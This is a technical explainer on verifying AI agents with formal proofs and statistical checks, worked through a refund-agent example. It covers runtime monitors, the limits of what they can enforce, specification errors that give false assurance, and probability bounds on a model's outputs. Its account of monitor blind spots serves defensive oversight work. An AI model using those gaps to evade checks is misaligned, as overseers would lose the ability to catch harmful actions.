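# Combining deterministic and statistical checks on AI agents: what formal verification can and cannot guarantee

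## What it means to verify an agent that acts differently each time

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with ordinary software. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next one. Formal verification means proving, by mathematical logic, that a model of a system meets a written specification, an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. ("Model" has two meanings here. Below, "language model" means the AI and "formal model" means the mathematical description that a proof is about.)

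An agent can act differently each time it receives the same request. An operator can still prove some of what they want to know about the agent, but has to estimate the rest. Verification therefore needs both deterministic checks, which always give the same verdict on the same input, and statistical checks, which give a score or an estimate with a known or measured error rate.

### The agent loop

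Suppose an online shop's refund agent handles 10,000 conversations a day, each with a different customer. It has three tools, which look up orders, issue refunds and send email. Lookups change nothing, but refunds and emails are hard to undo. Researchers study a similar agent in τ-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers. *CAST* (2026) reports that the benchmark's retail half has 15 tools, 7 of which write to the shop's database. The retail policy, which *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reprints, requires the agent to authenticate the customer first, refuse requests about anyone else's account, and get an explicit yes before changing an order.

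*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) breaks the loop into rounds. At round $r$, the agent's state $S_r$ consists of the customer's goal, the conversation so far, any retrieved material, the available tools and the condition of the outside world. The language model takes a text version of that state and generates an output $Y_r$, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A parser converts the output into an action $A_r$, and the environment returns an observation $O_r$. The software then updates the state to include what happened, producing $S_{r+1}$ for the next round.

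Suppose a customer writes that a mug arrived broken. The language model outputs text naming the lookup tool and an order number. The software parses this text, queries the order database and adds the result to the conversation: one mug, €18, delivered on Tuesday. The model then outputs text naming the refund tool and the amount 18. The customer gets the money only if the software passes that request to the payment system. Proposing an action is therefore separate from executing it, and a policy engine can sit between the two steps, using written rules to allow each proposal, block it or refer it for review. The recorded sequence of actions and results is called the trace of the run.

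### Where the variation comes from

The most familiar source is sampling. At each step the language model assigns a raw score $z_i$ to every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. $T$ is the temperature, a setting that flattens the distribution when high and sharpens it when low. Hydari and Iqbal give a simplified example with four possible next moves: look up the order, escalate, ask a question, or deny the request. With scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 63.7, 20.2, 14.2 and 1.9 per cent. Over 10,000 conversations, the agent would deny the request about 190 times. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would reduce that to about eight.

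One different token can change a whole run, because every later token depends on the ones before it. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured the variation between runs by giving six language models 19 office tasks, ten times each. The simulated tools always returned the same answer to the same call, so any difference between runs came from the language model. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order of tool calls scored 0.87 and the arguments inside the calls scored 0.69. The varying arguments did little harm in these tasks, since most were searches with different wording or dates in different formats. This finding does not extend to refunds, where the varying argument may be the amount.

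Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the highest-scoring token, often does not remove the randomness. Computers round after each addition, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains how this rounding can change an answer. A server processes many people's requests together in a batch, the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, and the load on the server sets the size of the batch. If two tokens are nearly tied, the rounding can decide between them. The company's researchers sent one prompt to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers agreed for the first 102 tokens, but at the next one, 992 put Richard Feynman's birthplace in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". When the researchers swapped in numerical routines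 whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines were slower. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best version took 42 seconds against the usual 26. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can also change the answers.

The effect is large enough to change whether an agent succeeds. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a fixed set of 500 programming tasks. One agent's success rate at temperature zero ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 per cent across ten identical runs. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 web development tasks flipped between pass and fail across two runs at temperature zero. Stronger agents seem to vary less. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran OpenAI's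 GPT-6 Astra five times, with different seeds, on 50 tasks that involve operating a computer. The agent earned full credit on 40 tasks in all five runs and on 5 tasks in none, so the result depended on the run for only 5 tasks.

The remaining sources of variation are outside the language model. The same lookup can return "in transit" at noon and "delivered" at one o'clock, or it can time out. The shop may also change its refund policy or the instructions it gives the agent. Most importantly, the inputs change, because each of the 10,000 daily conversations comes from a different customer with a different order and a different way of describing the problem. In ordinary operation, the refund agent therefore hardly ever repeats a run exactly.

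### What a fixed seed settles

The random draws in sampling come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers from a starting value called the seed. If two copies of a language model have the same weights, input text and seed, and their computation is numerically identical, they compute the same probabilities, make the same draw and append the same token. The same then holds for every later token, so their full outputs are identical. Hydari and Iqbal recommend such runs for regression tests and for reconstructing incidents, provided that the tool results are also recorded, since fixing the seed does not prevent a database from changing between runs.

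Fixing the seed makes the agent a function from inputs to traces. This removes the uncertainty about the random draw, but not the uncertainty about the input. Running the agent on a thousand old conversations shows what it does in those conversations, but tomorrow's customers will supply 10,000 new ones. Ordinary programs face unlimited inputs too, but engineers can often reason about all of them at once from the source code. For example, a line that rejects any refund above the order price covers every amount anyone could type. A language model's weights contain no such line for an engineer to check.

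An agent can behave consistently and still be wrong. GPT-6 Astra, for example, failed the same five tasks every time. One of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4 per cent of its tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4 per cent at temperature 0, the more repeatable setting. A refund agent that pays the wrong customer every time a certain phrase appears is no safer than one that does so occasionally, though it is easier to debug.

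### Random agents and random checks

A random agent can have deterministic checks as well as statistical ones, because whether the agent is random does not determine whether the check is.

A short program can check the rule that refunds on an order may never total more than the customer paid. It reads a trace, adds up the refunds and compares the total with the amount paid. It gives the same verdict on the same trace every time, whether the trace came from a language model, a human clerk or a random process. The coding benchmark above likewise uses fixed unit tests to pass or fail the work of agents that vary from run to run.

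Many evaluations use a second language model as a judge, and its verdicts can vary even when the agent's run is fixed. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) scored the same recorded runs three times with such a judge, and the success rates had a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points for one agent and 0.79 for another. Re-running agents from scratch gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points, so the judge added about as much noise as the agents did, though both amounts were small.

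A deterministic check on finished traces shows only whether those traces followed the rule. A guarantee about all future runs requires checking each action before it executes, so that a refund that breaks the rule never reaches the payment system, and proving that no refund can bypass the check. Such a proof treats the language model's output as unknown and covers every action it could propose, however unlikely. Concurrent programs have needed similar proofs for decades, because their parts interleave in a different order on each run and the proof must cover every possible order.

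Some proofs assume that the language model is deterministic. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) gives machine-checked proofs about groups of agents that share memory, where one agent may act on information that another has since changed. The formal model treats each output as a function of what the agent had read. Khan concedes that deployed agents break this assumption, but replies in part that a random system still produces individual histories, each of which a detector can classify. This is right for detection, but the proofs don't establish how often a given history will occur.

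### Safety and liveness

To prove or check a requirement, someone first has to write it as a condition on traces. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the definitions that computer scientists still use. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (if a program stops, its last state repeats forever) and a property as the set of acceptable executions.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Formally, if an execution $\sigma$ violates the property $P$, then some finite beginning of it, $\sigma_i$, is already beyond repair:

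$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

where $\beta$ is any continuation. "Never refund more than the customer paid" is a safety property. At the moment the total passes the price, the violation is there in the trace and no later action erases it.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Here no finite beginning is beyond repair, since every partial execution $\alpha$ has some continuation that satisfies the property:

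$$\forall \alpha\; \exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

"Every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets it" is a liveness property. No finite trace can violate it, because the refund could still come later. "Every customer who is owed a refund gets it within five days" is a safety property, because a trace that reaches the sixth day without a refund violates it.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the customer gets exactly one refund" combines "never more than one" with "eventually at least one". The two parts need different proofs. To prove safety, one finds a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Here, the total refunded starts at zero, and each permitted refund keeps it at or below the price. To prove liveness, one needs a measure of progress that cannot keep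 improving forever without the good thing happening. No such measure exists if the language model can always ask the customer another question. Limiting the number of rounds guarantees that the conversation ends, but not that the customer gets a refund.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of these ideas for finite traces, because real conversations end. "Eventually" then means "before the trace ends", so a program can check it once the conversation is over. Until then, the program can establish only that a safety property has been violated.

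### What a proof is about

Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, define a proof in this field as a mechanised, logically sound deductive argument about a formal model of a system. Claims about the deployed system, which is distinct from the model, rest on observation. Their example is the row-hammer attack, which changes a memory cell by repeatedly accessing nearby cells. If the attack succeeds on a verified system, it exposes the model's false assumption that only a write to a cell can change that cell, but it does not refute the theorem proved about the model.

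The best-verified software comes with a list of such assumptions. seL4 is an operating system kernel with proofs that reach down to its C code and, on some processors, to the binary. *What the Proofs Assume* lists what must be correct, including the hardware, about 340 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. These parts belong to the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the proved guarantee to hold in practice. The list is a strength because it shows sceptics which parts to examine.

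Proofs about agents depend on additional assumptions. The proof in *Containment Verification* (2026) applies to a state machine that represents the agent's software, not to the running Python program. It covers only properties of actions, their arguments and the system's state, so it does not establish whether the agent tells the truth. For the refund agent, a proof that no refund exceeds the price would assume that the order database holds the right price and that the payment system accepts requests only from that agent. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that testing and formalisation can narrow the gap between a formal model and the world, but cannot certify that the gap is closed unless someone sets explicit bounds on both what the stakeholders want and which part of the world counts.

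### Three kinds of claim

Claims about an agent's behaviour come in three strengths, and each needs its own sort of support.

| Claim | Refund example | Support |
|---|---|---|
| True of every run | No run refunds more than the customer paid for the order. | A proof about a formal model, plus reasons to believe its assumptions |
| Fails with at most a stated probability | A conversation produces a duplicate refund with probability at most 1 in 10,000. | A calculation in a formal model that includes probabilities |
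| Estimated from a sample | Reviewers found no unjustified refund in 120 randomly drawn conversations, so with 95% confidence the rate is below 2.5%. | Observed runs, drawn at random from the runs the claim is about |

The probability bound is the easiest to misread because it looks like a theorem but often depends on estimates from data. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a tool that watches an agent, records how often each action leads from one situation to another, and builds a probabilistic formal model from those frequencies. A program called a model checker then computes results such as the maximum probability of reaching a failure. The computation is sound for the learned model, but the frequencies are estimates, and the model may omit paths the agent has never taken. A failure probability of "at most 1 in 10,000" is therefore a proved bound only if something other than past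 runs justifies the model's probabilities.

A proof and a sample can support the same safeguard. Khan proved that one control program prevents agents from building on work that another agent has withdrawn, and then ran it with real language models. None of the 120 sessions with withdrawn work showed the error, which gave a 95% interval of 0 to 2.5 per cent for the error rate. The sample alone is much weaker evidence than the theorem, but it tests whether the program still works with real language models, which the theorem does not cover.

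## Sorting requirements into those that can be proved and those that must be estimated

An operator usually starts with a policy written in ordinary prose. The policy mixes limits that a few lines of code can enforce with expectations that only a reader can judge, so someone has to go through it line by line and decide whether each requirement can be proved or must be estimated.

Many published tests of agents don't include a list of requirements to sort. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety. In 61 per cent of them, the agent received no security or safety requirements, and in another 24 per cent it received only goals with undefined terms, such as refusing anything "unsafe". In one benchmark, the correct response was to refuse a question about whether a sales lead was qualified but to answer a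 nearly identical question, and no single written rule fits both cases.

### The procedure

Begin by rewriting the requirement as a statement about actions and results. "Be careful with large refunds" becomes "the agent never refunds more than 200 dollars unless a manager has approved it". Then ask:

1. Can a single trace show a violation?
2. Can a program compute every term in the requirement from recorded data?
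3. Does the enforcement point, where software can still stop the action, have that data in time?

If all the answers are yes, a policy engine can enforce the requirement, and an engineer can try to prove that no action bypasses the engine. If a term needs judgement, the check becomes statistical, because a person or a language model has to apply the term and will sometimes be wrong. If the data arrives too late, a program can find violations in recorded traces but cannot prevent them. If no single trace can show a violation, checking conversations one at a time cannot establish whether the agent complies, however good the checker is.

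### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

The question about single traces comes from a theorem in Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He proved that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it works by watching a run step by step and ending it when the next step would break the policy.

The argument builds up the definition of a safety property from the monitor's limits. A monitor has only one run to go on, so it must judge each run separately. A policy $P$ on a set of runs $\Pi$ must therefore have the form

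$$P(\Pi) \iff \forall \sigma \in \Pi:\; \hat{p}(\sigma)$$

where $\hat{p}(\sigma)$ means that the run $\sigma$ is acceptable. The monitor also has no information about the future. If it lets an unacceptable beginning $\tau$ pass in the hope that later steps will put things right, the run might end there. It has to reject $\tau$ together with everything that could follow:

$$\neg\hat{p}(\tau) \;\Rightarrow\; \forall \sigma:\; \neg\hat{p}(\tau\sigma)$$

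Finally, the monitor must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps, so some finite beginning $\sigma_i$ of that run must already be unacceptable:

$$\neg\hat{p}(\sigma) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i:\; \neg\hat{p}(\sigma_i)$$

Together, these conditions amount to Alpern and Schneider's definition of a safety property.

A monitor can't force an action to happen. In Schneider's example from electronic commerce, once a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver the service. It can't make the seller deliver, because a seller who stops has taken no forbidden step. Similarly, a monitor can block every action an agent might take except the refund a manager has just approved, but it can't make the agent issue that refund.

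A monitor cannot enforce some safety properties either. Suppose a rule forbids denying anyone a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. A finite trace can show a violation, but the monitor would have to stop time to prevent one. If the limit counts execution steps instead, the monitor can prevent a violation by halting the program. A five-day refund deadline has the same problem as the limit in seconds. Software can warn staff as the deadline approaches and detect when it has been missed, but there is no action it can block to prevent that.

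Schneider also showed that several monitors running together enforce all of their policies at once, so an operator can sort and enforce requirements one by one. In the same theory, enforcing a stricter policy also enforces any looser one, and the strictest policy blocks every action. An agent that never acts satisfies "refund at most 200 dollars", so the operator also has to measure whether customers get what they are owed.

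### Monitors that edit actions

A monitor that can do more than stop the run can enforce more requirements. Edit automata are formal models of monitors that can suppress an action, insert a new one, or hold one back and release it later. For example, the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is a liveness property. An edit automaton can still enforce it by holding each payment until the agent proposes the confirmation and then releasing both, so the payment never goes through if the agent never proposes one.

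The method depends on being able to hold the action without harm. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies gates for tool-using agents that must allow, block or replace each action before it takes effect. If such a gate allows an irreversible payment, the confirmation may never follow, but blocking the payment interferes with an agent that would have sent the confirmation. Ray proved that these gates enforce strictly fewer policies than edit automata, and that being able to replace actions does not close the gap. Holding a refund would also stall an agent that waits for the payment result before writing to the customer. The shop could instead build one tool that pays the refund and queues the confirmation email, which turns the requirement into one about ordinary software.

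### Requirements about many runs

Some requirements concern the whole set of runs, so no single run can violate them by itself. Secrecy is the standard example. Schneider explained that whether information leaks from $x$ to $y$ in one run depends on the values $y$ takes in other possible runs.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose two weeks have the same free slots, but Tuesday afternoon holds an ordinary meeting in one and a confidential interview in the other. If the assistant offers different slots in the two weeks because of the interview, it has leaked information about it, even though each offer lists only free slots and looks correct on its own. Detecting the leak requires comparing the two runs, so the rule against it is a condition on sets of runs,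 which computer scientists call a hyperproperty.

Pandey and colleagues proved that a monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm detects no violations of this kind. Any run taken alone complies, since there is no other run for it to differ from, so flagging it would be a false alarm. An operator can accept false alarms and block every message sent after the agent has read private data, or use information-flow tracking, which follows labelled data through the software but misses subtler influences. Otherwise, someone has to compare runs. If the agent is random, two offers may differ by chance, so the comparison needs enough runs for a statistical test.

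Violation rates are also properties of the set of runs. A requirement that fewer than 0.1 per cent of conversations end in an unjustified refund allows about ten such refunds in a day of 10,000 conversations. A single trace is compatible with this requirement whether or not it contains an unjustified refund, so the operator has to estimate the rate from a sample. The operator could also treat the day's payments as one long trace and cap their total. That cap is a safety property, but it limits the money lost, not the share of refunds that were unjustified.

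### Terms that need judgement

A requirement can have the form of a safety property and still depend on a term that no program can evaluate without error. Ray compares two rules for an assistant that handles email and payments. Enforcing a daily limit on transfers to each recipient requires only a running total for each. Enforcing a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients requires a judgment about whether a text contains personal data. Ray's theorem on what gates can enforce takes such judgments as given. In practice a classifier makes them, with some rate of misses and false alarms, so any guarantee about personal data is subject to those errors.

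It often helps to split a requirement into parts. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, did this for reports on damaged medical devices. Their software compares dates, identifiers and numbers exactly with the source documents, and gives free-text statements a similarity score. It detected over 83 per cent of fabricated structured values and 72 per cent of fabricated statements. As the first figure shows, a deterministic check can miss errors, for instance if the software fails to find a date in the text before comparing it. For the refund agent, a program can compare the amount in an email with the payment record, while a judge scores the accuracy of the explanation.

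### Six refund requirements

The procedure gives the following results for the refund agent.

| Requirement | Can one trace show a violation? | Can a program compute the terms? | Is the data available in time? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund at most 200 dollars without approval | Yes | Yes, from the amount and the approval record | Yes, if the engine can read that record | Enforce and prove |
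| Order looked up first | Yes | Yes, from the sequence of actions | Yes | Enforce and prove |
| Email only to the account holder | Yes | Yes, by comparing addresses | Yes, if every email passes through the engine | Enforce and prove |
| Unjustified refunds under 0.1% of conversations | No | No, a reviewer must decide what is justified | No | Estimate from reviewed samples |
| Every valid request eventually resolved | No | Partly: a program can read the case status, but "valid" may need a reviewer | No, there is no action to block | Add a deadline and estimate the share that meet it |
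| Tone is courteous | Yes | No | The text is available, but no exact test exists | Score with a judge of known error rate |

The answers in the table hold only under the stated conditions. An approval must come from a record that the manager's software writes. If the only evidence is a sentence in the conversation, a program would have to interpret it, and the requirement would move to the statistical group. The email rule depends on a complete list of the ways email can leave the system, including any receipt the refund tool sends automatically. Schneider makes the same point about a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which works only if the formal term "send" covers every way of sending.

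Three of these six requirements pass. The share was larger in the policies that Hong and colleagues examined. They checked whether any of six mechanisms in ordinary code could enforce each rule in three benchmarks. This was possible for 42 of 51 customer service rules, 17 of 18 rules for an in-car voice assistant and 34 of 57 medical records rules, or 74 per cent overall. All but 5 of these 93 enforceable rules needed only simple checks, such as comparing the arguments of a tool call with a database. The medical figure is weaker evidence because language models generated those rules, and customer service and car assistants are narrow settings. Still, the result suggests that code can enforce much of the policy for an agent with a fixed job.

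The remaining rules concerned tone, made-up information, common sense and following a procedure. The procedural rules in this group, such as asking for the passenger's details before the trip details, concern the order of questions in a conversation. "Order looked up first" is also about procedure, but a lookup is a tool call with a name and arguments.

Rewording a rule can move it from the group that must be estimated to the group that can be proved, but the new rule may be less convenient for customers. One airline rule forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and deciding what counts as asking takes judgement. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce that, but a customer who writes "I want my money back" will get nothing until the agent explains which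 word to type. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong payment is compared with an annoyed customer.

### How a wrong specification gives a clean verdict

Passing the three questions does not guarantee that the formal rule matches the policy. Take "order looked up first", where $a_i$ is the $i$-th action in the trace and $o$ is an order. The shop means that the agent must look up the same order it refunds:

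$$\forall i, o:\; a_i = \mathrm{refund}(o) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists j < i:\; a_j = \mathrm{lookup}(o)$$

Someone in a hurry might write a rule that requires only some earlier lookup:

$$\forall i, o:\; a_i = \mathrm{refund}(o) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists j < i\; \exists o':\; a_j = \mathrm{lookup}(o')$$

If the agent looks up order 17 and refunds order 71, it breaks the policy but satisfies the looser formula. A policy engine built on that formula allows the refund. A proof that the engine enforces the formula is still correct, and checking a year's traces against the formula finds no violations. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance. It can be worse than having no check, because people who see a clean report have a reason to stop looking for violations.

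A rule can also pass every trace because its condition never applies. If the formula mentions a tool called "issue_refund" and the shop has renamed the tool "create_refund", no action matches, so no trace can violate the rule. Logicians call such a rule vacuously true. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a case from an attempt to have a language model translate legal rules into code. Three of the translations ran without error messages but were wrong, one of them because its check was vacuously true. The researchers discovered these mistakes only while preparing the paper, after they had accepted some of the translations as correct.

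### Translating policies with language models

Writing formal rules takes expertise, so operators have reason to give the job to a language model. The best-known test of this skill uses the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), in which a domain file defines the possible actions and a problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. A conventional program called a planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

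*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 145,918 text descriptions paired with correct problem files. The tasks involve stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Some descriptions list every fact, and others only summarise the arrangement, for example by saying all the blocks form one tower. The language model receives the description and the domain file and must write the problem file.

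Grading is hard because many different files can describe the same problem. Earlier tests often checked only whether a planner could solve the problem in the generated file, but a file for the wrong task can also be solvable. Planetarium's algorithm turns the starting state and the goal into graphs that connect objects to the facts about them. It adds any facts the file leaves out that must hold in every reachable goal state. It then looks for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the generated problem identical to the reference. Zuo and colleagues proved that the algorithm accepts a file exactly when it is equivalent to the reference.

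In their tests, 96.1 per cent of GPT-4o's files were syntactically valid and 94.4 per cent were solvable, but only 24.8 per cent described the right problem. The best fine-tuned model, a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, reached 34.2 per cent. Many files declared types for their objects in domains that have no types, and the scores rose considerably when the researchers ignored this error, so not all of the failures came from misreading the task.

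Those figures are now out of date, although Dantas and colleagues (2026) still use them as their main evidence that specification is the bottleneck. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on samples of about 60 Planetarium problems, with up to two rounds of automatic repair. GPT-5.5 described the right problem in 93 per cent of cases, or 98 per cent when the prompt included a worked example. Claude Opus 4.7 was right every time in both settings, and its first attempts were right in 97 and 98 per cent of cases. The small GPT-4.1-mini was right in only 27 and 42 per cent. Planetarium has been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on its problems, but *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports similarly high scores on another benchmark. Its translation system,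 running on GPT-5.4, solved every problem in three of that benchmark's four sets and over 90 per cent in the fourth.

The remaining errors can go undetected. In one of the GPT-5.5 runs, all 59 files passed the parser, the planner, the plan validator and a language model acting as critic, yet four of them described the wrong problem. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of the critic's verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. The critic had accepted 3 unfaithful files and rejected 8 faithful ones. On problems with durations and quantities, which are closer to a refund policy, the files from the two stronger models matched the reference in only 7 to 25 per cent of cases. That comparison is strict enough to reject valid alternatives, so the true accuracy on such problems is unknown.

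Benchmark descriptions are also tidier than most policies. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) used 90 goals that employees of a game-testing company had written in their own words. Half could not be expressed with the available terms, and the right answer was to say so. Six models from 2025 were correct in 92 to 96 per cent of cases, but each wrote a formal goal for two to four of the 45 inexpressible requests. A policy engine would enforce an invented rule just as it would a real one.

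### Finding and repairing errors

Ideally, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), the prose policy and the formal policy should agree on every decision in every situation the system can reach. Nobody can check this directly because the prose is ambiguous, but each of the available methods catches some of the errors.

A clarification dialogue addresses ambiguity by asking the user what a requirement means. The 200-dollar limit could apply to each refund, each order or each customer. If a customer requests separate refunds for two broken 150-dollar lamps, a per-refund limit allows both, but a per-customer limit does not. A language model that writes the formula without asking will choose one of these readings without telling the user. Balyo and colleagues recommend adding such dialogue to translation systems, and Dantas and colleagues report that tools which question the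 user reduce errors, though some remain. A dialogue cannot settle a case that neither the user nor the tool raises.

Other faults are visible in the rules alone, such as a rule that can never fire because an earlier one always takes precedence. Conventional software is much better than a language model at finding these. In *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), static checks, which analyse rules without running them, found every structural fault the researchers planted. Language models reviewing sets of 64 rules found an unreachable rule in only 2 or 3 of 10 cases.

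Test traces compare the formal rule with examples whose right answer people already know. Four short traces are enough to start testing the lookup rule:

| Trace | Policy | Looser formula |
|---|---|---|
| Look up order 17, refund order 17 | Allow | Allow |
| Refund order 17 with no lookup | Block | Block |
| Refund order 17, then look it up | Block | Block |
| Look up order 17, refund order 71 | Block | Allow |

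Only the last trace exposes the mistake, so the choice of examples matters more than their number. Each rule needs at least one trace that breaks it, since a vacuous rule passes any set of good examples. Someone other than the formula's author should also write the tests, because the author may repeat the same misunderstanding in them. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a language model drafted a rule from one policy sentence in five separate runs, and every final version passed six hidden test cases. This is encouraging for single sentences, but six cases could miss many errors.

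A proof can cover all traces if someone can state a simpler property that the whole policy should guarantee. *Tether* (2026) applies this to a policy of 24 rules with many exceptions. The user writes the intended property, and a language model tries to prove it in the proof checker Lean or find a trace that violates it. The language model's mistakes are harmless here because Lean rejects invalid proofs. For the refund agent, the property might be that no sequence of allowed actions refunds an order for more than its price. Trying to prove this would expose a conflict between the property and the detailed rules, but not a mistake that appears in both.

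People who know the business have to make the remaining comparisons. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends checking that every requirement in the prose has at least one formal rule and that every formal rule has a basis in the prose. The first check finds omitted requirements, and the second finds invented rules like those in Balyo and colleagues' tests. The legal translations showed that reading formulas is a poor way to make these comparisons. A refund manager will judge more reliably whether a particular customer should have received a refund. Errors tend to be quick to fix once a reviewer has found them. In the legal experiment, the language model corrected its translations within two or three rounds after the researchers told it what was wrong.

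## What can be proved about the language model itself

The rules in the previous section apply to actions, so software can enforce them whatever the language model proposes. An operator may also want a proof about the model, for instance that it rarely proposes an excessive refund. Randomness does not rule out such a proof, because a language model with fixed weights is a function that turns a text into probabilities for the next token, and mathematicians can prove things about probabilities. So far, the proofs cover either one prompt at a time or networks far smaller than a language model.

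### Bounding the probability of a bad output

Suppose the refund agent has just looked up the €18 mug that arrived broken. The shop wants to know how likely the agent is to refund more than €18 as its next action. The possible outputs form a tree, and the language model computes a probability for each branch. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the whole output.

In a toy version of this tree, the language model begins a refund with probability 0.80 and asks for a photo with probability 0.18. Once it has begun a refund, it enters 18 as the amount with probability 0.90 and 180 with probability 0.05.

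| Output | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Refund 18 | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 | Compliant |
| Ask for a photo | 0.18 | Compliant |
| Refund 180 | 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 | Violating |
| Refund any other amount | 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 | Unexplored |
| Any other first move | 0.02 | Unexplored |

The compliant outputs have a total probability of 0.90, the violating output has 0.04, and 0.06 is unexplored. If all the unexplored outputs comply, the agent breaks the rule with probability 0.04. If they all violate it, the probability is 0.10. The true value $p$ must lie between these two numbers. In general, if $V$ is the set of explored outputs that violate the rule and $C$ the set that comply,

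$$\sum_{s \in V} \mu(s) \;\le\; p \;\le\; 1 - \sum_{s \in C} \mu(s), \qquad \mu(s) = \prod_i P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1 \ldots t_{i-1})$$

where $t_i$ is the $i$-th token of the output $s$. More exploration narrows the range. If the next step finds that the language model fills in the amount 9 with probability 0.03, another 0.80 × 0.03 = 0.024 is compliant and the upper bound falls to 0.076.

Sampling gives a weaker guarantee. If the shop drew 100 outputs for this prompt and 4 were excessive refunds, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 1.1 to 9.9 per cent. This is similar to the range from the tree, but up to one in twenty intervals made this way will not contain the true value. The tree's bounds always contain it, provided that the deployed agent uses the same probabilities as the calculation. The rounding differences between servers described earlier can change those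 probabilities slightly.

### Bounds for real language models

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes such bounds for real language models. At each step it takes the most probable unfinished output and runs the language model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens. When an output is complete, a deterministic check classifies it. The bounds are valid after every step, so the user can stop at any time. Wadhwa and colleagues proved that no method that extends one output per run can resolve everything above a chosen probability in fewer runs. To save memory, BEAVER drops very improbable tokens, but it counts their probability as unexplored, so the bounds stay valid.

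A 2026 revision of the paper reports tests on five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The tests checked for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text, using 300 prompts for each task, set in contexts meant to provoke violations. A prompt counted as risky if BEAVER proved that the probability of a violation was above 10 per cent, safe if it proved that the probability was at most 10 per cent, and open if it proved neither. For toxic text, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had 54 risky prompts, 142 safe ones and 104 open ones, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 had 279 risky, 1 safe and 20 open. For insecure code, between 120 and 161 of the 300 prompts stayed open for each model, at most 49 of them because BEAVER ran out of its computing budget. Most of the others stayed open because BEAVER stops once every unresolved output has a probability of at most 0.1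 per cent, and these outputs can together be probable enough to prevent a verdict.

Wadhwa and colleagues also tested a baseline that drew outputs at random and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones. Its bounds are also valid, but random draws often repeat the same likely outputs. On toxic text, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as the baseline did, with less than a quarter of the computation.

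The results hold for the tested weights, for sampling at temperature 1 and for answers of at most 16 or 32 tokens. That may be long enough for a refund call with an order number and an amount, but it is too short for a conversation, and the number of outputs to explore grows rapidly with length. BEAVER also needs the full next-token probabilities. A language model's developer has access to these, as does anyone running an open-weight model, but a shop that rents a model through an online interface does not.

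Language models that write out their reasoning before answering pose a further problem, because the reasoning is too long to search. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each of 10 prompts per task and computed bounds on the probability of a violation in the answer that followed each chain. In the coding task, someone reading only the reasoning would have missed some risky answers. Among the chains whose draft code passed the security check, 22 per cent for one model and 49 per cent for another led to a final answer with a proven violation probability above 10 per cent.

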